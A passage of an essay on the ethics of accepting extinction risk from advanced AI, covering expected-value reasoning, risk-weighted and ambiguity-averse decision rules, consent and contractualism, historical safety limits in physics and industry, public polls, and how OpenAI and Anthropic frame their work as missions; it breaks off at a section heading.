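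The first bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 Earths, so the rule favours it. The same is true of every later bet:

| Bets | Earths if all are won | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 1 in 10²⁹ | 7.2 |

The expected value rises with each gamble because the prize grows slightly faster than the chance of winning it shrinks, but someone who never stops gambling is almost certain to destroy everything.

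Bankman-Fried gave a qualified yes. According to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, he answered "With one caveat": the second Earth must be a real addition, not a place people would have settled anyway. Just before this, he had said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to total welfare. When Cowen said that repeated bets would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

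Caroline Ellison, a former colleague, went further at his fraud trial in 2023. She testified that he had talked about being willing to risk destroying the world on a coin flip if winning would make it twice as good, according to a court reporter quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023). In 2024, the judge, Lewis Kaplan, described him as willing to "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth", according to the same reporter's account in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

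His crimes do not refute the expected-value rule. He spent customers' money without their permission, which is wrong even when the expected value is positive. The mathematical problem would be the same if an honest person took the bet.

AI development could resemble this bet if each new model brought both a large benefit and a chance of extinction. Suppose each model doubled the value of the world but had a 10 per cent chance of ending it. The expected-value rule would favour every release. After 22 models, the expected value would be about 413,000 times today's, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be below 10 per cent.

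A defender of the rule can reply that nothing can keep doubling in value. If the world's value can't exceed 10 and has already reached 8, winning the 51 per cent bet adds only 2. The expected value of playing is then 0.51 × 10, or 5.1, which is less than 8, so under the rule it is better to stop. A limit on the prize thus prevents endless gambling, as in economists' models where each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last. But it doesn't prevent a single large gamble early on, when there is still a lot to win.

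### Rules that give more weight to the worst outcome

Another response is to change the rule. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may care about how a gamble's possible results are spread out as well as about their average. In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is:

worst outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (difference between the outcomes)

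The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q for every chance q, the rule is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², which gives a 90 per cent chance of success a weight of 0.81. This caution is in addition to any diminishing value of wealth or years, which B and L would already include.

At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, ordinary expected value requires benefits worth at least a ninth of the loss, or 11 per cent. With r(q) = q², building is better only if:

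0.81 × (B + L) > L

Under Buchak's rule, the benefits must be worth at least 23 per cent of the loss. If the benefits equal the loss, the break-even risk falls from 50 to about 29 per cent. The rule makes people more cautious, but it does not rule out the gamble.

Critics object that people who follow this approach may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. There is also no agreed way to choose r. Not building AI may be risky too. If humanity had a 2 per cent chance of dying out without superintelligence, and a successful launch removed that danger, the smallest acceptable benefit would fall from 23 to 19 per cent of the loss.

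Buchak's formula still needs a probability. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, applies when people don't trust any single figure. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins. They can't consistently believe that both colours have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, so they must be avoiding the uncertainty itself.

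A strict version of this attitude judges the gamble by the worst probability that seems credible. If the best estimate of extinction risk is 10 per cent but anything from 1 to 30 per cent is credible, people should act as if it were 30 per cent. A milder version takes the average of the two ends, which is 15.5 per cent. The table compares the rules for the same gamble:

| Rule | Smallest benefit that would justify building |
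|---|---|
| Expected value at 10% | 11% of the loss |
| Average of the ends of a 1–30% range | 18% of the loss |
| Buchak's rule at 10%, with r(q) = q² | 23% of the loss |
| Worst case of a 1–30% range | 43% of the loss |
| Worst case of a 0–70% range | 233% of the loss |

The last row uses the range that covered the middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers. The strict rule's result depends almost entirely on which pessimistic estimates count as credible, and if a 100 per cent risk is among them, no benefit could be enough.

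Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour waiting either. Nobody knows how well a ban would work, or how many lives safer AI could save in the meantime. Someone who judges building AI by its worst credible outcome has to judge the alternatives the same way.

### Would it be better not to use numbers at all?

People still have to decide, even if the only probabilities they have are made up. AI Impacts argues that policies are already large bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states the guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that decision-makers have no alternative to rough estimates when doing nothing is one of the options.

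An expected-value case for a ban also depends on a judgement about how much AI's benefits are worth. Someone who uses this reasoning to support a permanent ban because of a 10 per cent extinction risk implies that the benefits are worth less than a ninth of what humanity could lose. If they would ban AI at a 1 per cent risk, they imply that the benefits are worth less than 1/99 of that loss. These judgements may well be right, but people can question them only if someone states them. A person who opposes AI because nobody consented to the risk does not need this calculation, but a ban would still have consequences for people who are ill now.

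Stating a number can also mislead, because a guess of 10 per cent looks like a measurement after it has been used in a few calculations. A better way to use the estimates is to ask which disagreements would change the decision.

Suppose again that success with AI is worth as much as humanity stands to lose, and that a delay would halve the risk but reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting is better if the risk today is above about 9.5 per cent. The researchers' median of 5 per cent is below that threshold and their mean of 16.2 per cent is above it, so we can't tell from the surveys whether to accept this delay. If a shorter delay halved the risk and reduced the benefit by only a hundredth, waiting would be better at any risk above about 1 per cent. Going ahead would still be better at the superforecasters' estimate, but people who put the risk at 5 per cent and people who put it at 16 per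 cent could agree to wait.

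## May a company impose this risk on people who have not agreed to it?

A surgeon must ask a patient before operating, and may not operate if the patient understands the choice and refuses, however good the odds of a longer life. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery leaves out this need for consent. A few people at a few companies would make the choice for eight billion people, hardly any of whom they have asked.

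Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the leading textbooks on AI, uses the comparison with Russian roulette that Bostrom rejects. In an interview quoted in StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, he said that AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being" and "without our permission". Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that in February 2026 Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them.

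Bostrom fairly objects to the Russian roulette metaphor because a roulette player has nothing to gain, but his objection doesn't address the complaint that companies lack permission to impose the risk. A doctor who secretly gave a patient a drug with a five in six chance of curing them and a one in six chance of killing them would be committing a crime, even if the patient might have agreed to take it.

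According to Bove, Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop, but that any company stopping alone would fall behind its rivals and its investors would remove its chief executive. This may explain why they carry on, but pressure from rivals doesn't mean the public has agreed to the risk. Russell therefore blames governments, which could stop all the companies at once.

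### Can eight billion people consent?

Nobody could literally obtain everyone's consent, because babies can't give it and a single refusal would block the project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that a rule designed for individual patients does not work for large groups. If everyone affected by a railway or a power station had a veto, nobody could build one. He also objects that informed consent only lets people accept or reject an option that somebody else has designed. People asked to say yes or no to superintelligence could not ask for a slower or narrower version of it.

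Societies usually deal with this problem through law. A government can license a chemical plant even if some neighbours object, because the neighbours could vote, give evidence and go to court. A company that goes ahead without such a process can't claim that authority. Even a licence from the US government would be an odd basis for risking everyone's lives, since only about 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States.

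Russell wrote in a statement on a US Senate website that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe. Under such a rule, a company couldn't launch a system merely because nobody had proved it dangerous. But regulators would still need to know how much risk people could reasonably be expected to accept.

### What could each person reasonably reject?

Contractualism is a family of moral theories about what people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and many small benefits to others can't add up to outweigh one person's serious objection. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker is in agony after an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuers can help only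 by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon concludes that they should interrupt it, even if millions of people are watching.

It is harder to say what people could reject when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

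Vaccine 2 looks wrong if we judge by the outcome, because about 1,000 children will die, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But it looks right if we consider each child's prospects beforehand. All the children exchange a disability they would otherwise be sure to have for a tiny chance of death, and most parents would choose that for their own child. Philosophers call these approaches ex post and ex ante contractualism.

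Frick defends judging by prospects because judging by outcomes would forbid many ordinary activities, such as flying. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, who lose far more than any passenger gains from a quicker journey. Yet people on the ground also benefit from living in a world with air travel, and each of them faces only a minute risk.

The same reasoning could permit launching superintelligence. If a successful launch would give everyone another 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom assumes, then launching improves almost everyone's prospects even if the risk of extinction is high. A theory known for protecting individuals from being sacrificed for the general good would then allow a company to risk everyone's lives.

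But the gamble has to be good for each person, not just on average. In Bostrom's case where success adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33 per cent for someone who is sure to get the treatment. Someone with a one in ten chance of getting it can expect to gain two years, so their break-even risk is about 5 per cent. People who expected no benefit could reject any risk.

The theory can also support launching early when most people would be better off waiting. In the next table, the risk is assumed to be 50 per cent today and to fall by 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch is assumed to end ordinary deaths. The table also uses Bostrom's simple assumption that each person's death rate is constant.

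| Years a person can expect without superintelligence | Chance of surviving a launch today | Chance of living to a launch in ten years and surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 11% |
| 40 | 50% | 64% |
| 60 | 50% | 70% |

Most people alive today have decades left, so they should want to wait. But contractualists compare the strongest individual objections, not the number of people on each side. The person with 5 years left loses 39 percentage points if we wait, while the person with 60 years left loses only 20 if we launch today. On this simple reading, the person with 5 years left has the stronger objection, which favors launching today. The result changes only if an objection to being put in danger counts for more than an objection to not being rescued.

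Frick adds that people who carry out a plan in stages must be able to justify each stage when they reach it. Judging a plan only by each person's prospects at the start would seem to allow a lottery that picked a few children for lethal medical experiments in order to save the rest, since every child's chances would improve before the draw. Frick thinks this would be wrong because, after the draw, the experimenters would have to justify themselves to the particular children they were about to kill. Similarly, a company couldn't defend launching an AI system by pointing to the odds when it began the project if its safety tests had since gone badly.

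### Why does extinction strain this reasoning?

Judging a risk by each person's prospects, like using Jones's models, treats a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies the same way as a separate 1 per cent risk to each person, which would kill about 80 million people and spare the rest. Each person is equally likely to die in either case, but only the shared risk could end humanity.

Judging by outcomes doesn't capture this difference well either. In the vaccine case, we can weigh the children who die against the children who stay healthy. If AI kills everyone, everyone has a complaint and there are no survivors who have benefited. A contractualist who thinks the possibility of this outcome rules out a policy would have to reject every risk of extinction, however small. One who instead gives complaints less weight when the outcome is less likely would give a 1 per cent chance of death 1 per cent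 of the weight of a certain death, which is judging by prospects again.

Contractualists consider only what people owe to one another as individuals. But in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives people a reason to preserve it apart from any benefit to particular individuals. If he is right, even unanimous consent might not justify the risk, because everyone could agree to risk their own lives, but it is less clear that they would be entitled to risk ending humanity.

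Hansson proposes a more political test in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and allows exceptions only when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel, and the same traffic laws apply to all drivers.

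Frontier AI does not currently meet this test. Most people pose no comparable danger to the heads of frontier labs and have no enforceable claim to a share of the benefits. A one-sided risk might still be fair if the people exposed to it had such a claim and a say in the rules. A company could therefore improve its case by binding itself to share its gains and accepting outside control, which would help much more than a promise it could later withdraw.

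### Would a ban also kill people without their consent?

Supporters of AI can reply that a ban would also cause deaths among people who have not agreed to it, if superintelligence would have saved most of those who now die of ordinary causes. A dying person who would accept the risk from AI for a chance of being cured might reasonably object to healthier people blocking it.

The usual answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Philippa Foot described a close parallel in a 1967 paper on abortion and double effect. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. Foot thinks the hospital must not make the gas, even though five deaths are worse than one and nobody wants the other patient to die. On this view, a company that launched a lethal AI would have killed people, while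 a company that declined to build it would only have failed to save people.

But the patient in the other room gains nothing from the gas. If that patient had the same disease as the five, they might want the hospital to take the risk, just as parents might want the riskier vaccine. So the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters less when the people in danger could also benefit. But the hospital would still have to ask, because doctors may presume consent to emergency treatment only when a patient cannot answer.

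It is also unclear whether a ban on AI counts as causing deaths or as failing to prevent them. A company that stays out of AI fails to rescue people, but a government that bans AI stops others from rescuing them, which is closer to causing their deaths. Still, governments sometimes stop a rescue that endangers bystanders. Police may stop an ambulance speeding through a crowded market. Drug regulators block untested treatments even though some patients die waiting, and the case for stopping an AI launch is stronger because it risks everyone's life, while those patients would mostly be risking only their own.

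Some numbers show how much the distinction can do. If causing a death is k times as bad as failing to prevent one, the break-even risk becomes:

p* = B / (B + k × L)

The table applies this to an average person with 40 years left.

| How much worse it is to cause a death (k) | Success adds 20 years | Success adds 1,360 years |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | 33% | 97% |
| 10 times | 4.8% | 77% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 25% |

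The distinction between causing a death and allowing one is a much better argument for waiting until AI is safer than for never building it. Someone who expects success to add 1,360 years of life would find a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable only if they thought causing a death was more than 300 times as bad as allowing one. But if causing a death is even ten times as bad, a year's delay is justified when it lowers extinction risk by about 0.08 of a percentage point, instead of the 0.8 needed if the two are equally bad.

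### Is any risk of extinction acceptable?

Some people refuse to make this calculation at all. Kurt Cobb's *Altman to humanity* (Resilience, 2026) argues that no benefit could justify even the smallest risk of destroying civilisation, and that people should abandon any product with a "nonzero chance" of doing so. The title of the Current Affairs article suggests much the same rule, that a product that could wipe out humanity shouldn't exist.

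The rule has practical advantages. Regulators wouldn't need to estimate how many diseases AI might cure, and a company couldn't justify exceeding the limit by promising larger benefits. Cobb acknowledges that industrial societies have repeatedly broken the rule, for example by building nuclear weapons.

However, nobody could obey this rule if it were taken literally. Nobody can prove that a new vaccine or an ordinary computer program has exactly zero chance of leading to human extinction through some extremely unlikely chain of events. Robert Nozick raised a version of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), when he asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before taking that chance no longer counts as a violation. If no chance is small enough, almost everything people do is wrong.

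A rule against imposing any risk of extinction could forbid both building advanced AI and giving it up. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of our species to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. They found that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, but not zero. If advanced AI could prevent such a disaster, giving it up would also carry a risk of extinction.

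One way to make an absolute rule workable is to ignore risks below a certain threshold, set for the whole industry instead of for each model. Even without a threshold, the problem of tiny risks does little to defend imposing a danger that one puts at 10 per cent, because the risks that make an absolute rule unworkable are thousands or millions of times smaller.

### What risks have other fields accepted?

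In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the US bomb project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, he had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

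The story may not be true. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's idea at the time, said that ignition was impossible and that nobody had calculated a small chance of it. Compton gives a stricter standard in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He recalls that the scientists agreed not to make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or sea, and that he thought Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending humanity. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues found no danger in practice but recommended more work, because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. Whatever limit the scientists used, they chose it in secret for everyone on Earth.

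Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider. Critics feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could turn ordinary matter into more of themselves. The laboratory's director appointed a committee, which concluded that the collider was safe, partly because cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A separate group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the risk below 1 in 50 million.

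Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought these limits were less reassuring than they sounded. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million meant up to 120 expected deaths. The committee's most cautious limit, which relied on observations alone, allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation, people should accept no more than about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of extinction each year. He would have set a lower limit if he had counted future generations.

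Richard Posner, a US judge, made an economic case against the collider in *Catastrophe* (2004). He assumed that its risk of causing human extinction was 1 in 10 million a year and put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered low. That gave an expected cost of $60 million a year, and he doubted that the experiments were worth it. He also worried that physicists were judging the safety of their own field's experiments.

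CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published another safety review in 2008, before starting the larger collider near Geneva. According to CERN, cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million such experiments would. This is strong evidence that the collider is safe. We have no similar evidence about superintelligence, because no natural process has tested it.

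Regulators in other industries mostly set limits for accidents that leave survivors. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell starts from a one in ten million chance of nuclear meltdown a year. Extinction would be far worse, so he suggests a limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point. Designers calculate much lower risks for the newest reactors, however.

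| Source of the limit | Highest risk | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in 1 million, once | Destruction of the Earth |
| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | About 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | Human extinction |
| Russell's suggestion for AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | Human extinction |
| US nuclear benchmark | 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor | Serious damage to the core |
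| UK safety regulator's usual limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard |
| Aircraft design standards | About 1 in a billion for each flight hour | A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft |

The British limit is the easiest to compare with AI because it concerns one person's chance of dying. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is about 1 per cent a year, or 100 times the limit. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit, but the UK regulator would still expect a company to keep reducing the risk until further reductions cost far more than they were worth. The limit also doesn't account for the extra harm of everyone dying together.

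The most widely quoted comparison is with aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Expert forecasts imply that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous, which would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year. But the aviation figure is based on actual deaths, while the AI figure is an average over disasters that may never happen and that, if the experts are right, will most likely cause no deaths in any given year.

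A more basic weakness of all these comparisons is that colliders, reactors and airlines did not offer the prospect of a longer life for everyone. They provide knowledge, electricity and travel, and their limits are strict partly because people would lose little by doing without any one of them.

Smallpox inoculation is a better precedent on this point. In 1760, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that eliminating smallpox would raise life expectancy at birth from about 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months. He assumed that inoculation killed about 1 person in 200, and still thought the state should encourage it. Jean d'Alembert replied that a person might reasonably refuse to risk immediate death for a few more years at the end of life. People now disagree about superintelligence in nearly the same way. But families could decline inoculation, and when it went wrong it did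 not kill everyone.

### What risk does the public accept?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute, a non-profit, launched the statement on 22 October 2025 with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it.

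The Statement's ban is conditional, unlike Cobb's absolute rule. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, a signatory, as saying that the Statement simply requires adequate safety measures. The Statement does not define adequate safety or say how anyone would measure public support. A majority vote in one country might count as strong buy-in, but it would leave out most of the people at risk.

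Aguirre, who heads the institute, said of AI developers that none of them "has been asking humanity if this is OK". His institute had asked some Americans. Its pollsters surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They also asked about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled human experts and work autonomously. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the institute's summary give these results:

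| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Companies should develop it under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

News reports often understate opposition to superhuman AI by quoting the 64 per cent who opposed it for now, when almost half of that group opposed it permanently. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, overstated the opposition when he said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He was relying on the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which found that only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The other 95 per cent included people with no clear opinion and some who were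 happy for companies to develop it at a normal commercial pace.

In a Bryson Gillette poll, 58 per cent of respondents thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. The pollsters did not ask how small the risk would have to be, so the poll does not show whether people who want proof of safety would accept a risk of one in a million or no risk at all.

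Other polls measure worry about AI instead of willingness to accept a risk. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25 per cent of 3,543 Australians surveyed in October 2025 believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20 per cent in 2023. In a survey of 2,010 Australians for the *AI attitudes report* (2026) by Minderoo, which campaigns on the issue, 46 per cent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and almost two-thirds said it was moving too fast. Someone can think AI does more harm than good because of scams and lost jobs without having a view about extinction.

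The most relevant evidence comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers questioned 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel reports three findings about acceptable risk:

- 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
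- 80 per cent would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The people who refused the 1 per cent risk turned down a very good bet by Bostrom's measure. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the average person with 40 years left would face an expected loss of 0.4 of a year, in return for an expected gain of almost 20 years. They may have doubted that the benefits were real, or cared about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests, for example because they care about grandchildren or future generations, or because they misunderstand what is good for them.

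Häggström guessed that most people would reject such a risk even to live to 1,000. The survey gives his guess some support, but the reward it offered was much smaller, and only half of the respondents refused. Some of the other half may have been unsure rather than willing to accept the risk, but the result shows no consensus for an absolute rule.

Support for the 10-year delay is harder to reconcile with a simple count of deaths. If the catastrophe were extinction, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would prevent 360 million expected deaths. Over the same ten years, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes, and supporters of faster development would say AI could have saved many of them. Noetel doesn't mention those deaths in describing the question. Support might fall if pollsters pointed them out, or rise if pollsters pointed out that a catastrophe could prevent future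 generations from existing.

People who would accept some risk may still not want a company to make that choice for them. Only 23 per cent of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, according to Noetel. In a survey of 2,000 US adults, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle found very strong support for monitoring AI. When the Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, Americans favoured scientific organisations and government regulators, and the companies developing it came fourth.

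## Does describing frontier AI work as a mission restrain recklessness or hide it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their work as a mission, meaning a moral goal they pursue for humanity, rather than as an ordinary business with a dangerous product. This could make them more careful, because staff and outsiders can hold their leaders to the goal. It could also hide recklessness by presenting a risk to people's lives as something done for their benefit.

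### What do the companies say they are for?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must.

OpenAI feared a race that would leave no time for safety precautions, so it also promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better than even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

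OpenAI would give up a great deal by keeping this promise. But it would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The promise would never apply while OpenAI was in the lead, however dangerous its own systems were. If it did apply, OpenAI would help someone else build AGI.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited this promise as a safeguard, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to remove the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles without mentioning the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so the promise's status is unclear. Altman says in the same post that OpenAI will be transparent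 about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't explain why he left out the promise.

He does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the old promise, this could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. He doesn't say what would start such a period.

OpenAI has also rewritten the mission statement in its tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the 2024 version reduced several sentences to one, which says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The removal is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it seems, because that sentence closely matches the mission in OpenAI's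 2018 Charter, which has a whole section on safety.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's values, says the company believes AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

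Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 25 per cent without Anthropic, and the company's research and example lower it by 3 percentage points. Its presence also makes other labs hurry. If that adds 2 points, the risk falls to 24 per cent and the bet is a good one. If it adds 5 points, the risk rises to 27 per cent, and the company has made AI more dangerous even though it was founded to make it safer. Askell and colleagues don't give a number for either effect.

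This argument doesn't depend on AI's benefits. It could also justify joining a race to build something with no benefits, if others were certain to build it and joining made it safer.

Askell and colleagues add that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. They also say Anthropic must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it. This will be hard in practice, because once sales count as a contribution to safety, a precaution that reduces sales seems to reduce safety too.

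### How does a possible cure become a duty to build?

The step from AI's benefits to a duty would look something like this:

1. AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people a year.
2. The longer the cures take, the more people die.
3. Anyone who can save lives at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
4. A careful company can build the AI that would find the cures.
5. A careful company therefore ought to build it, and soon.

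Each company makes parts of the argument in writing, but not all of it. Altman says that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because of its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". Askell and colleagues write that copies of Claude could defeat ancient diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty. They also say that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, and that the risk of being too cautious is as real as the risk of being harmful.

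That last claim is about how Claude should treat its users, and it makes sense there because a model that refuses to explain a drug's side effects could hurt someone. The same claim would be a bad rule for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because nobody can correct extinction the way a company can correct an overcautious model. Askell and colleagues recognise this difference when they say humanity can get some things wrong but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from.

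The weak point in the argument is the phrase "at a reasonable cost". If the cost includes a chance of killing everyone, we can't tell whether it is reasonable without knowing how large the chance is and whether the people at risk accept it. We would also need to know what evidence would make the company stop. The companies' statements of purpose say little about any of these:

| Text | Benefit | Size of the risk | Who bears it | When the company would stop |
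|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI that benefits everyone | No figure | Humanity in general | When a careful rival is close to AGI |
| Altman's principles | An excellent life for everyone | No figure | Society in general | When serious safety problems need solving, with no trigger named |
| Claude's constitution | Cures and an end to poverty for billions | No figure | Humanity in general | No trigger named |

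Surgeons have to tell patients about the risks before operating, but nothing requires an AI company to tell the public about the risk of extinction. It would be unfair to expect every mission statement to give a probability, since hospitals don't put their death rates in theirs.

### Why might a mission make a company more careful?

A mission affects who applies for jobs. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a company that shares their worry, and some will end up making decisions about training and release. A company that talked only about profit would attract fewer of them and might listen to them less.

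A mission can also help managers defend an expensive precaution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and it could lead some investors to value the shares less. If it does, those investors expect the purpose to reduce their returns. However, under the Delaware law that governs such companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, which excludes everyone else who might die in a catastrophe.

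Perhaps the best argument for a mission is that it gives employees a standard for judging their leaders. A researcher at an ordinary company who objects to a profitable product can appeal only to the law or to personal conscience. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can also argue that the leaders are failing at their own stated purpose.

### Why might it hide the danger?

The opposing argument is that a mission can hide recklessness by changing how people see the company. A company that risks other people's lives to cure cancer looks like a benefactor, even though it would look reckless if it imposed the same risk to make money.

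Describing the work as a mission also puts objectors at a disadvantage. Someone who proposes a five-year delay will probably be asked about the patient who will die in four years. They should have an answer, but the developer also owes one to the patient's healthy children, who might die because the company didn't wait. People are less likely to ask the developer for that answer if they think of the company as a rescuer.

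A mission can also be so broad that it rules nothing out. OpenAI could cite the benefit of humanity to justify pausing a model's training, then cite it again to justify releasing that model a few weeks later. Both decisions may be right, but no one could determine that from the mission alone.

Openness about the danger can disarm critics, because people tend to trust a company that admits its product might be deadly. After Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague that AI could kill everyone, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that admitting such a risk doesn't make it acceptable to go on creating it.

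### What do people who worked there say?

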